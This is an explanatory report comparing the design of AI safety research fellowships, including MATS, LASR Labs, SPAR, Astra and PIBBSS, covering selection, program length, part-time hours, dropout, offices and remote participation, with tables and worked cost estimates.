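# Design choices in AI safety fellowship programs and their tradeoffs

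## What AI safety research fellowships are and how they are built

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed-term program in which people new to the field carry out a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from misuse or from systems acting against their operators' intentions. Many fellowships also take projects in AI governance, which concerns the laws, institutions and company rules around AI. A typical program lasts about three months. Nonprofits run most fellowships, though the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI now have their own.

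A fellowship falls between a course and a job. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, treats ARENA, a four-to-five-week technical bootcamp, as preparation for the research programs. At the other end, she lists a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers who already pursue their own agenda. A fellow does research from early on, like a resident, but with close supervision and an end date.

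Organizers set few formal requirements. Pivotal's past fellows range from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals without degrees, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). LASR Labs, another London program, has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. But Pivotal accepts only around 3% of applicants, and Häberli and colleagues estimate that similar programs accept 1–5%. Larkin relays an estimate of 3–10% for the selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for the part-time remote ones.

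Programs use different terms for the same roles. A fellow may be called a "participant", "scholar", "mentee" or "associate". This report calls the experienced researcher a "mentor", but LASR Labs and GovAI use "supervisor" and some other programs use "project lead".

### From application to final presentation

MATS, the largest of the technical programs, selected fellows for its winter 2027 cohort (everyone who takes part in one run) in three stages. Applicants first submitted a general application with short essays and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced went through central evaluations, which for empirical research included tests of coding and "research taste", the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. They also applied to particular streams, groups of fellows working under one mentor or mentoring team. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams,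 often added interviews or work tests, and ranked the applicants they wanted. A matching procedure combined the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

Some programs match fellows with mentors or projects after admitting them. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, helps admitted fellows develop project ideas and find mentors, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. During an opening "week 0" at LASR Labs, participants study and criticize a handful of proposed projects, state their preferences and are assigned to teams. Early matching gives mentors a say over who joins, but it makes an applicant's chances depend on the taste of a few mentors. With late matching, organizers can select for general ability, but they then have to find a suitable mentor for everyone they admitted.

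The main phase follows, a fixed period that every fellow in the cohort completes. At MATS, the fellow and mentor usually define the project together in the early weeks. MATS tells applicants to expect to meet with their mentor for at least an hour a week, with more frequent contact by text message. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows progress, helps with obstacles and keeps in touch with the mentor, but does not supervise the science. Pivotal Research and Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, also offer weekly meetings with both a mentor and a research manager.

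MATS requires every fellow to complete two milestones by set dates. In past cohorts, these were a research plan due around the middle of the program and a poster presented at a closing symposium, where people from the wider field come to see the work.

After the main program, many fellows can apply for a further funded period called an extension phase, which lasts 6 to 12 months at MATS. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, and about 75% of fellows continue. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in MATS, so an advertised length of 12 weeks can cover less than half of what a fellow receives. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months, and ERA offers its top fellows positions of six months or more.

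### The programs

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Its research topics range from experiments on language models to policy and biosecurity. It operates in Berkeley and London and is moving to three cohorts a year, a change it announced with its first autumn cohort.

Britain has the densest cluster of these fellowships. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) organizes its whole program around an academic-style paper that a small team writes and submits. Its teams work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organizations share. Pivotal's fellows also work there, each with an external mentor, on AI safety or governance. ERA takes technical projects, governance projects, and projects in what it calls technical AI governance, such as methods for verifying how much computing power a developer uses. GovAI, the Centre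 for the Governance of AI, runs three-month seasonal fellowships. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a program in which fellows investigate a topic of their choice. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes work other than traditional research, such as managing a policy project proposed by a partner organization.

The PIBBSS Fellowship recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and pairs them with AI safety mentors. The organization that runs it, formerly also called PIBBSS, is now Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The summer 2026 cohort met in London, and the next is planned for Cape Town, with about 20 fellows.

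Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship for people who want to move into full-time AI safety work or found an organization. It has an empirical stream and one for strategy and governance. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organizations pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one with their mentors.

The two company programs are newer. Anthropic launched its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The current version lasts four months, and Anthropic says it admits cohorts on a rolling basis. Safety is now one of several tracks; USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* also lists security, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot for external researchers. Fellows may work from Constellation's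 offices or remotely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

Other programs are part-time. SPAR matches aspiring researchers with remote projects led by mentors, who get help with their own work. The Future Impact Group (FIG) places research associates with project leads in AI policy, technical safety and philosophy, according to its *Our Fellowship*. AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest programs, forms teams around proposed projects; Larkin lists the team application period as 13 to 29 November 2026. Dovetail, a small research group, takes fellows for mathematical work on agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it can be expected to behave. In the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a small group spends seven weeks of the Australian summer on discussion and project work, with calls beforehand and support afterward.

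The formats of twelve of these programs compare as follows. Lengths that organizers give in months appear as approximate weeks.

| Program | Cohort | Weeks | Hours a week | Place | Alone or in a team | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Jan–Apr 2027 | 12 | 40 | Berkeley or London | Individual, sometimes with others in the stream | Research plan and final presentation |
| LASR Labs | Jan–Apr 2027 | 13 | Full-time | London | Teams of 3–4 | Submitted paper |
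| PIBBSS | Nov 2026–Feb 2027 | About 13 | Full-time | Cape Town | Individual, with a mentor | Symposium presentation |
| ERA | Jan–Mar 2027 | 10 | Full-time | Cambridge, UK | Individual, with a mentor | A completed research project |
| Pivotal Research | Jun–Aug 2026 | 9 | Full-time | London | Fellow with an external mentor | Usually a paper or policy brief |
| GovAI, Research Track | Jan–Apr 2027 | 12 | Full-time | London | Individual | Report, article, op-ed or blog post |
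| Astra, at Constellation | Sep 2026–Feb 2027 | About 22 | Full-time | Berkeley, with a London hub | Fellow with a mentor | None specified |
| Anthropic Fellows, per UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* | Next start Jan 2027 | About 17 | Full-time | Berkeley or London | Not specified | A public output, such as a paper, is the goal |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, per Help Net Security | Sep 2026–Feb 2027 | 21 | Not specified | Berkeley or remote | One output per fellow | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
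| SPAR | Feb–May | About 13 | 5–20 | Remote | Team under a mentor | Demo Day presentation |
| Future Impact Group, per FIG | 2025 | 12 | 5–10 | Mainly remote | Associates on a lead's project | None specified |
| Sydney AI Safety Fellowship | Jan–Mar 2026 | 10, with 7 in person | 13–18 in the main weeks, lunches included | Sydney | Not specified | A project |

### Three aims that pull designs apart

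Much of the variation in the table comes from what organizers want a fellowship to achieve. Some want fellows to find out whether research suits them, some want results worth publishing, and others want fellows to get AI safety jobs soon afterwards. Most organizers would welcome all three outcomes, but the aims call for different programs.

Programs that test fit need to keep the commitment small. SPAR invites people to learn whether the path is right for them, and they can take part for as little as five hours a week, without leaving a job or a degree. The Sydney organizers call career advancement "merely secondary" to equipping fellows to make a difference, and they prefer applicants who are open to changing direction. According to *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, every participant in the first run was meant to have a project, but only one had a research project. The rest used the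 seven weeks to decide whether to shift their careers or prospective doctorates towards AI safety. That is a poor result if judged by publications, but the program may have worked well as a test of fit, since a participant who concludes that research is the wrong career has learned something valuable from a short commitment.

An organizer who wants publications cannot give fellows as much freedom. LASR Labs contrasts its design with individual mentorship and open-ended exploration. Each team gets one week to evaluate projects and twelve to write and submit the paper. The company programs also emphasize publication. In one earlier cohort of the Anthropic program, over 80% of fellows produced papers, according to UChicago's page. This emphasis favors questions that a newcomer can answer in a few months, which may not be the most important ones.

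For placement, the people a fellow meets matter most. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that many fellows are likely to join organizations that take part in the program, so mentors are also potential employers. Staff introduce the other fellows to openings elsewhere. The program reports that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. LASR Labs reports 90% for its alumni in AI safety or security, and MATS reports 75% for those who finished before 2026. These figures are impressive, but they don't measure the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the program. Programs that reject more than nine in ten applicants select people who might well have found such jobs anyway. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship makes this point about its own alumni, including the three of five fellows from its first in-person intake who work in the field.

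The conflict is clearest when a project goes wrong. Suppose a fellow finds in week six of a twelve-week program that the central hypothesis is false. If the main goal is a paper, the mentor would probably narrow the question to what the data can still support. If the main goal is to test fit, nobody needs to rescue the project, because how the fellow handles the setback is itself informative. If the main goal is a job, the remaining weeks may be best spent on a short, honest write-up and several conversations with people who are hiring.

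Organizers mix these aims. LASR Labs treats the published paper as evidence that helps its author get hired. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists a deeper understanding of the field, contacts, skills and a professional profile alongside the research project. Mixing aims is reasonable, but organizers still have to decide which one to sacrifice when time runs short.

### What every choice spends

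Mentor time, money, staff time and fellows' own time are all scarce. Mentors are usually the hardest to get more of, since most have demanding research jobs elsewhere. Money can come from philanthropy. For example, *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, records a recommended grant of £230,010 for LASR Labs. Staff select applicants, manage research, run the office and organize events. Fellows give up the work or study they would otherwise have done, which doesn't appear in any organizer's budget.

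To put numbers on these tradeoffs, this report uses an invented program with 30 fellows and 10 mentors that runs for 12 weeks, full-time and in person.

Each fellow in the example program works 40 hours a week, for a total of 14,400 hours across all fellows. If each fellow meets alone with a mentor for one hour a week, the mentors spend 360 hours in meetings, or 36 hours each, not counting reading and messages. If the fellows instead work in ten teams of three, with a one-hour weekly meeting per team, the mentors' total falls to 120 hours, but fellows no longer meet with a mentor alone.

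Other decisions also use staff, fellow and mentor time. If each fellow meets a research manager for half an hour a week, the meetings take 180 hours of staff time over the program, and managers need more time to write notes and talk to mentors. A compulsory three-hour weekly workshop takes 1,080 fellow hours, or 7.5% of the fellows' working time. Extending the program by two weeks would add 2,400 fellow hours, 60 mentor hours if mentors meet fellows individually, and two more weeks of rent, meals and stipends (the payments that cover fellows' living costs).

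## Program length and weekly hours

Most full-time fellowships last between 9 and 13 weeks, but organizers keep adjusting the length. At MATS, for example, the main phase lasted 8 weeks in summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*) and 10 weeks in the next cohort (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). It was 10 weeks again in 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and 12 in summer 2026. MATS then went back to 10 weeks for autumn 2026 and has announced 12 for winter 2027.

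| MATS cohort | Main phase | Weeks | Hours, at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 July–1 September | 8 | 320 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 8 January–15 March | 10 | 400 |
| Summer 2025 | June–August | 10 | 400 |
| Summer 2026 | June–August | 12 | 480 |
| Autumn 2026 | 28 September–4 December | 10 | 400 |
| Winter 2027 | 19 January–10 April | 12 | 480 |

The main phase grew from 8 to 10 weeks, as the table shows, but most of the winter fellows had a slightly shorter program overall, at 400 hours compared with 420 for the summer 2023 cohort. The summer fellows began with four weeks of online training, which MATS (then called SERI MATS) planned at 10 hours a week for the first two weeks and 40 for the last two. This added 100 hours to the 320 in the main phase. For most of the winter fellows, MATS replaced the training with weekly strategy discussions during the main phase. Organizers who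 move preparation online can shorten the expensive in-person phase, but fellows still have to find time for the preparation.

Other full-time programs are shorter or longer than MATS, ranging from 9 weeks at Pivotal to about five months for Astra and the OpenAI pilot. In 2024, LASR Labs ran for 12 weeks, with one for choosing projects and 11 for writing the paper. It now runs for 13, with the extra week spent on the paper. A five-month program gives fellows almost twice as long as a 12-week one before anyone has to decide about an extension.

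### How much fellows can finish in ten weeks

The best evidence that ten weeks is short comes from the fellows who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 cohort. Almost all of them told MATS they continued because they were excited about their research. They generally felt they had only begun to build momentum during the main phase, and they were far from having publishable results.

This evidence is biased because MATS was asking people who had chosen to continue. Of the 36 fellows in the extension, 16 answered the closing survey and 18 took part in the follow-up about five months later. But 50 of the cohort's 63 fellows had applied for an extension, so wanting more time was common, though some of them may have applied because they had no job to go to.

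Fellows also liked the extension because it had fewer events and commitments. They described the main phase as a time to learn how people in AI safety think and talk, and the extension as a time to run experiments. An organizer could therefore recover some momentum by scheduling fewer events, without adding weeks.

Mentors ran into the same limit. After the winter cohort, far fewer of them said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors (16 of the 23 that winter), who expected more than a 10-week program could deliver. This is the organizers' own explanation, but it fits what the fellows reported.

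Research time grows faster than program length, because some parts of a program take about the same time however long it is. If fellows need three weeks to settle in and choose a question, and one week to prepare a final presentation, an 8-week program leaves 4 weeks for research, a 10-week program leaves 6, and a 12-week program leaves 8. Going from 8 to 12 weeks makes the program 50% longer but doubles the research time. The three-week figure is a guess. LASR Labs allows one week for choosing a project, while MATS has usually asked for the research plan only around the middle of the program.

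The two MATS retrospectives allow a rough comparison of the 8-week program in summer 2023 with the 10-week program the following winter. Fellows' average likelihood of recommending the program was 8.9 out of 10 in the summer and 9.2 in the winter. Mentors' support for their fellows' continued research averaged 8.1 both times. The clearest difference was in how many fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a research career. That number rose during the 8-week program, according to Rocket and colleagues, and fell during the 10-week program.

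The organizers attribute the difference to the winter fellows concentrating on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. The two extra weeks may also have helped. But MATS also changed its offices, its support for fellows and many of its mentors between the two cohorts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of program length.

Ten weeks of individual work looks too short if an organizer wants a submitted paper from every fellow, unless an extension follows. LASR Labs teams submit a paper in 12 weeks, but each team has three or four people, so a paper takes 36 to 48 person-weeks. A MATS fellow working alone has only 10 to 12. Ten weeks may be plenty when the main goal is for fellows to test their fit.

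### What a longer program costs

Extra weeks take time from mentors' own research. In winter 2023–24, the average MATS fellow reported about three hours a week of communication with a mentor, and the median fellow reported two. At three hours a week, adding two weeks to the example program would take 180 hours of mentors' time in total, compared with 60 hours for weekly one-hour meetings. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because when fellows share a meeting, each of them counts its hours.

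When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the mentors, 74% said mentoring had taken time from their projects outside MATS. A longer program may also change who agrees to mentor. A researcher with a deadline in week 11 might accept a 10-week commitment but turn down a 12-week one.

Fellows also have to take time away from their studies or jobs. Almost half of the winter 2023–24 fellows were students, and 21% said they would otherwise have been working at a technology company outside AI safety. A 12-week program from June to August fits inside many universities' summer vacations. A program from September to February takes up a whole term and the start of another, so most students would need a leave of absence. The difference between 10 and 12 weeks probably matters less to people with jobs, since few employers will grant either. Once they have resigned, the availability of funding or work afterwards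 matters more.

Some flexibility at the start and end of a program helps. MATS may let fellows with urgent prior commitments arrive late or leave early. The Sydney program, which runs into the start of the Australian university year, also makes allowances for students' schedules. Such exceptions are easy to grant when fellows work alone, but in a team the other members have to pick up the absent fellow's work.

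Visas can also cap program length. In 2024, MATS noted that the United States typically limited visits by non-citizens to three months, barely longer than a 12-week program.

For these reasons, an organizer might keep the main phase short and offer more time only to some fellows. Mentors and fellows then commit to ten or twelve weeks at first and decide about the next six months once they know how the work is going. However, fellows have to reapply in the middle of their research.

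### Fitting two or three cohorts into a year

A program's length also limits how often it can run. The table shows how much of a 52-week year different schedules fill, assuming the remaining weeks are split evenly into breaks between cohorts.

| Cohorts a year | Weeks in session | Weeks left | Average gap in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 12 weeks | 24 | 28 | 14 |
| Two of 13 weeks | 26 | 26 | 13 |
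| Two of 22 weeks | 44 | 8 | 4 |
| Three of 10 weeks | 30 | 22 | 7.3 |
| Two of 12 weeks and one of 10 | 34 | 18 | 6 |
| Three of 12 weeks | 36 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Three of 17 weeks | 51 | 1 | 0.3 |

LASR Labs leaves long gaps between cohorts. Its summer 2026 cohort runs from 20 July to 16 October, and its winter cohort runs from 11 January to 9 April. That leaves 12 weeks between the two, and 14 weeks before the next summer cohort if it starts at the same time of year. Staff can use those weeks to recruit supervisors, prepare projects and fix problems from the previous cohort.

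MATS has chosen the tighter calendar, and the only reason it gives for moving to three cohorts a year is to expand capacity for research and talent development. It doesn't say that the third cohort is why the autumn program lasts only 10 weeks, but the dates make this a reasonable inference. A 12-week program starting on 28 September would end on 18 December, a week before Christmas, and the break before the winter cohort would shrink from six weeks to four. But MATS also ran 10-week programs when it had only two cohorts a year, and it returns to 12 weeks in winter 2027 with three, so the third cohort explains at most the length of the autumn program.

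Staff have less free time between cohorts than the gaps in the calendar suggest, because they also have to select fellows. Applications for the MATS autumn cohort closed on 7 June, 16 weeks before the start. LASR Labs also leaves 16 weeks between its winter deadline and the first day, and MATS leaves 19 for its winter cohort. With three cohorts a year, one starts about every 17 weeks, so staff are nearly always selecting the next cohort while running the current one. They also have less chance to learn from one cohort before recruiting the next. The deadline for the MATS winter cohort passed on 6 September, three weeks before the autumn fellows arrived, so nothing that happens during the autumn cohort can affect who applies for the winter one.

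An organizer with a fixed number of weeks to fund has to choose between more people and more time for each. If the example program ran three 10-week cohorts, it would take 90 fellows a year. Two 15-week cohorts would use the same 30 weeks of office space and the same 900 fellow-weeks of stipends but take only 60 fellows. If each fellow spent four weeks settling in and presenting, as above, the 90 fellows would have 540 weeks for research in total, and the 60 would have 660. Longer cohorts therefore suit a program meant to produce research, while shorter ones suit a program meant to find out which of many people are good at it, if it has enough mentors for a third cohort.

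### How many hours a part-time fellow works

Part-time programs often run for as many weeks as full-time ones but involve far fewer total hours. This table assumes a 40-hour week wherever organizers say only that a program is full-time.

| Program | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | About 22 | 40 | About 880 |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 17 | 40 | About 680 |
| LASR Labs | 13 | 40 | 520 |
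| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| ERA | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| SPAR | 13 | 5–20 | 65–260 |
| Future Impact Group | 12 | 5–10 | 60–120 |
| Sydney, in-person weeks | 7 | 13–18 | 91–126 |
| AI Safety Camp | Several months | Varies | About 100 |

The figure for AI Safety Camp comes from *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by an independent researcher who interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. A Future Impact Group associate who works 10 hours a week for 12 weeks works 120 hours in total, or three full-time weeks. At 5 hours a week, the total is one and a half full-time weeks. Even at the maximum of 20 hours a week, a SPAR participant works half as many hours as a LASR fellow.

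Organizers shouldn't expect a three-month part-time program to produce the same output as a full-time program of the same length. A literature review, a replication of a published result or one well-defined experiment might fit into 100 hours, but one newcomer probably can't produce an original paper in that time. Part-time programs do produce papers, but they usually assign several people to a question that a mentor has already defined, and many groups keep working after the program officially ends.

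A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* who took part in both AI Safety Camp and MATS wrote that the camp had less impact on them, which they found unsurprising because MATS is full-time and in person. But the camp influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, and it cost very little. This is only one person's account, though it is roughly what one would expect from the difference in hours.

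### Meetings in a short week

Part-time fellows spend a larger share of their program hours in meetings than full-time fellows do. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, for example, runs on Saturdays from 10 to 6, with an optional second day during the week. Its timetable allows 5 to 10 hours a week for projects and another 8 for discussion, preparation, reading, a speaker, self-organized activities, mentoring and two lunches, so between 44% and 62% of program hours go to something other than the project. Over the seven weeks, fellows get 35 to 70 hours of project work. This division is sensible for a program meant mainly to help people think about their direction, but it leaves little room for research.

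Even a few fixed activities can take up much of a part-time fellow's week. Suppose that a mentor meeting, a check-in with a research manager, messages and notes take 3 hours a week. A full-time fellow working 40 hours has 37 left for research, a 10-hour fellow has 7, and a 5-hour fellow has 2. Going from 5 hours to 10 gives a fellow three and a half times as much research time. A minimum of 8 or 10 hours might be better than 5 for any project that involves writing code, since someone with only two hours a week for research will spend a good part of them remembering where they stopped.

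The larger difficulty with part-time programs is that they need more mentor time for each hour of fellows' work. A weekly one-hour meeting supports 40 hours of work by a full-time fellow, but only 10 by a fellow who works 10 hours a week. If all 30 fellows in the example program worked 10 hours a week, they would contribute 3,600 hours instead of 14,400, while individual meetings would still take 360 hours of mentor time. Meeting in teams of three would reduce mentor time to 120 hours, or one hour for every 30 hours of fellows' work. This is probably one reason part-time programs so often build teams around a mentor's project.

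That ratio benefits the fellow. Someone who spreads 120 hours over 12 weeks gets twelve chances to hear that an approach won't work, compared with three for someone who works the same hours in three full-time weeks. For this reason, part-time work suits slow projects, including those that depend on other people's replies or on experiments that run for days.

SPAR requires every project to produce a midterm and a final report, according to its listing for mentors, *Mentor*, which also says mentors should expect to give 2 to 10 hours a week. The two reports could easily take a tenth of the time of someone with 65 hours in total, but they are a small burden on someone with 260.

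### Who needs a part-time program

Many suitable people can't take three months away from their other commitments. SPAR began as a program for students in that position. In spring 2023, a student organization called the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) matched 38 participants with 12 researchers. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) explains that university groups had a standard introductory course but no equally common next step for strong students who had finished it. A research project during term would let these students gain experience and test their fit. SPAR's spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, so there seems to be demand for the format.

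Part-time places also suit people much later in their careers. A senior engineer or academic may have more to contribute than most full-time applicants but be giving up more if they resign to take part. The Sydney organizers note that senior fellows may make progress in fewer project hours. Parents and other carers may have the skills and interest but no free weekdays.

A full-time program can admit a few such people part-time. MATS will consider 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with significant other responsibilities, though those who need a J-1 visa, an American visa for exchange visitors, can do this only remotely or from Britain. These fellows still finish with their cohort after 12 weeks, so they get 240 hours instead of 480. To give them the same amount of research time as full-time fellows, an organizer would have to keep the mentor and funding in place for 24 weeks,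 which is feasible for one or two people but hard to arrange for a whole cohort.

### Who finishes

Limited evidence suggests that part-time programs lose more people than full-time ones. MATS reports that none of the 36 fellows in its full-time 2024 extension dropped out or left early. These fellows had passed two rounds of selection and had secured funding, so they are a poor guide to dropout among volunteers who study or work during the day.

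Good completion figures for the part-time fellowships are hard to find. BASIS lists the projects and some of the write-ups from SPAR's first round but doesn't report how many of the 38 participants finished. AI Safety Camp reports that all fourteen teams formed at an earlier virtual camp presented their findings at the end, but a team can present even after half its members have left. The ninth camp had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, so the organizers could hardly have followed up with everyone who stopped participating.

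*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a remote program with full-time and part-time tracks. Its organizers aimed to lose no more than 33% of participants, which people with experience of similar programs had told them was respectable. In one of BlueDot Impact's part-time online courses on AI safety, 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round, and 67% attended the eighth session (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Fellowships should lose fewer participants than an online course, because they select harder and each fellow has a mentor who expects results. Still, the organizer of a new part-time fellowship would be wise to plan for losing between a fifth and a third of the cohort.

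Short hours are only one possible cause of dropout from part-time programs. These programs are also more often remote and unpaid, and they accept more beginners, any of which could make leaving easier.

How much dropout harms the research depends on whether fellows work alone or in teams. Suppose a third of the 30 fellows in a part-time version of the example program leave. If everyone has an individual project, ten projects end unfinished. If the fellows work in ten teams of three and each decides independently whether to leave, about three teams will stay intact, four or five will lose one member, and two will have one person left. The chance that a given team loses everyone is 1 in 27. Most projects would survive, although the two people left on their own would need a smaller question and more of the mentor's time.

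## Location, remote participation and visas

An organizer can take over a whole site, rent desks in a hub office that several AI safety organizations share, split the cohort between cities, or let everyone work from home. Some remote programs bring their fellows together for a week or two.

In winter 2023–24, MATS used Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, as both office and housing. Many of those fellows then moved to LISA, a shared office in London, for their extension, and the winter 2027 cohort will work in both cities. LASR Labs and Pivotal run in person at LISA, while SPAR is remote. Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS) starts with two weeks in Cambridge and continues online, according to yeedrag, a blogger who applied to seven AI safety programs.

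Full-time programs usually expect fellows to come in person. MATS considers remote requests case by case and leaves the decision mostly to mentors, many of whom are open to remote work when a fellow has family obligations. Constellation considers remote work for the Astra Fellowship only in rare cases. GovAI expects fellows to work in its London office but sometimes accommodates exceptional senior candidates, who may find it harder to move for three months.

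### What fellows gain from sharing an office

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that a core part of the program comes from daily contact with the cohort and others in the field. A fellow who can't get an experiment to run can ask the person at the next desk, who may have recently fixed the same problem. A remote fellow has to decide that the question is worth a message and know whom to send it to. In-person fellows also hear over lunch about jobs and unfinished research that nobody would have thought to email them about.

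When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others chose their peers. Nearly all of these fellows had spent at least part of the program in person, so we can't infer from their answers how much they would have gained from a remote cohort.

In the same survey, the median fellow across the whole cohort gained five people to ask for career advice and five potential collaborators. The five of 63 fellows who took part entirely remotely reported smaller gains in professional contacts, which Rocket and colleagues see as a sign that their networking events helped.

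This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The group had only five people, and MATS didn't choose at random who would stay at home. Someone who can't travel because of a job or children may also have less time to meet people online. The numbers are also rough, since some fellows reported fewer contacts at the end than at the start. The organizers attributed this mostly to day-to-day variation in how people judged the question.

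Moving to a hub city doesn't guarantee useful meetings with the researchers who work there. MATS took its winter fellows to lunch at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, and some were disappointed because there were so many fellows for each person who worked there. A dinner at Constellation scored about one point higher than the same event had in the previous program, when MATS hosted it in its own office. The organizers think the new venue helped because fellows met more people from Constellation. Several small visits would probably work better than one large reception.

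Splitting a cohort between cities also reduces the number of peers each fellow can meet. If all 30 fellows in the example program share an office, there are 435 possible pairs. With 15 fellows in each of two cities, only 210 pairs share an office. With 25 in one city and 5 in the other, 310 do, but each fellow at the smaller site has only four peers there. A small second site therefore makes most sense inside a hub office, where fellows can get to know people from other organizations. Constellation does this by offering Astra fellows who live in Britain a place at LISA.

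Fellows who share an office may still have a mentor in another country. One winter 2023–24 fellow found it hugely valuable to talk through ideas with a mentor who joined only by video. Another, who described the mentorship as remote, had one 20-to-30-minute call a week near the end and got almost no help with the project by message. These are only two comments, but they suggest that a mentor's attention matters more than their location.

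Location can also affect which program a good applicant chooses. Yeedrag had offers from ERA in Cambridge and Astra in Berkeley, and accepted Astra partly to return to Constellation.

### Lighthaven and LISA

Lighthaven has six detached buildings, an outdoor event space and a large library. MATS shared it with Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization whose team works there, and a few independent researchers. Rocket and colleagues worried that fellows who lived and worked in the same place would find it hard to stop working. They also worried that a former inn would feel too informal for a professional program. Most fellows were satisfied on both counts:

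| Question | About right | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between work and life | 44 | 8 worked too much; 4 didn't work enough |
| Balance between "cozy" and professional | 47 | 8 wanted a more professional office; 1 wanted a cozier one |

About four in five fellows were content with their work-life balance, so living on site doesn't seem to have caused widespread overwork. The survey can't show whether the eight who worked too much would have worked less if they had lived off site. One fellow who enjoyed living and working among so many people still found it "a little bit much" at times.

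Some mentors found the site less suitable. One had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area, without a table. Another got less done there than at Constellation, probably because people interrupted more often. MATS had asked mentors about their needs beforehand and says it would have found private space if these two had raised the problem during the program. A few closed rooms that mentors can book would prevent most of these problems and cost far less than a new site.

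The typical fellow rated the office as a significant part of the program's value. But Lighthaven was not noticeably more important to fellows than MATS's previous offices had been to alumni in earlier surveys. Fellows rated the office relative to other parts of the program, which may have improved, and many had never worked in an office before. Even so, these surveys provide little evidence that an organizer should pay much more for a special campus than for a good ordinary office.

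PIBBSS moved to LISA in 2024 for a three-month residency. The organizers wanted the practical advantages of a working office and more contact with the wider AI safety community. Fellows liked the free meals and snacks and being around many people working intensely. One called LISA "definitely an improvement over working from home" or from an office unconnected with AI alignment. PIBBSS chose these comments for a public retrospective, so they don't show how many fellows agreed.

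PIBBSS also found that its 2024 fellows integrated better with the field than the 2023 cohort had. The new office may well have helped, but they were also more senior on average, and PIBBSS had hired a dedicated program director. She organized semi-regular events with researchers in London, which some fellows valued highly.

The shared office did not by itself make the cohort close, and PIBBSS listed better cohesion among the things to improve. It had cut its usual closing retreat for lack of money and later decided that a clear ending mattered more than it had thought. Organizers who move into a hub office should still set aside time and money for the fellows to meet as a group.

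Fellows don't always use the desks they ask for. MATS reports that during the 2024 extension, 58% of the London fellows worked from LISA regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never despite having signed up. These percentages match seven, three and two people out of twelve, so the group may have been very small. MATS also invoiced each fellow separately for office use, which created extra work for everyone. In an independent phase like this one, an organizer could rent fewer desks than there are fellows and pay for them under a single contract.

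### Remote programs with time together

Two organizers in Finland ran a six-week technical bootcamp for 12 people. Participants studied a fixed curriculum online for five weeks, then met in Finland for a one-week research project. The organizers didn't have the money or time to host everyone for longer. They thought a curriculum of set exercises could work remotely, but that open-ended research benefited much more from having people in the same place.

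Participants worked together only a few times during the remote weeks, although the organizers set up a virtual office and matched people for pair programming. Some lived 16 time zones apart, and participants went through the material at different speeds. The organizers regretted not holding regular social events from the beginning, since participants never got to know each other properly. Coffee chats started about halfway through but soon died out.

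Remote work allowed people who couldn't attend a long in-person program to apply. About half the cohort studied part-time, and the organizers believed they would have lost very talented participants if they had required full-time work.

Their experience suggests that a fellowship with only one week together should hold it near the start. Fellows would then know whom to ask for help during the remote weeks, and they could choose their research questions while together. MARS begins with its two weeks in Cambridge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, two new Anthropic fellowships that begin in January 2027 require a one-week orientation in San Francisco. One is for scientists and engineers, and the other is for fields such as philosophy and law. Meeting at the end makes the most sense when fellows need to combine separate pieces of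 work or present to potential employers.

A short stay saves a lot on accommodation but nothing on flights. Housing all 30 fellows in the example program takes 2,520 nights for 12 weeks and 210 nights for one week. Either way, the organizer has to pay for up to 30 return trips. Two separate weeks, one at each end of the program, would take 420 nights and up to 60 trips.

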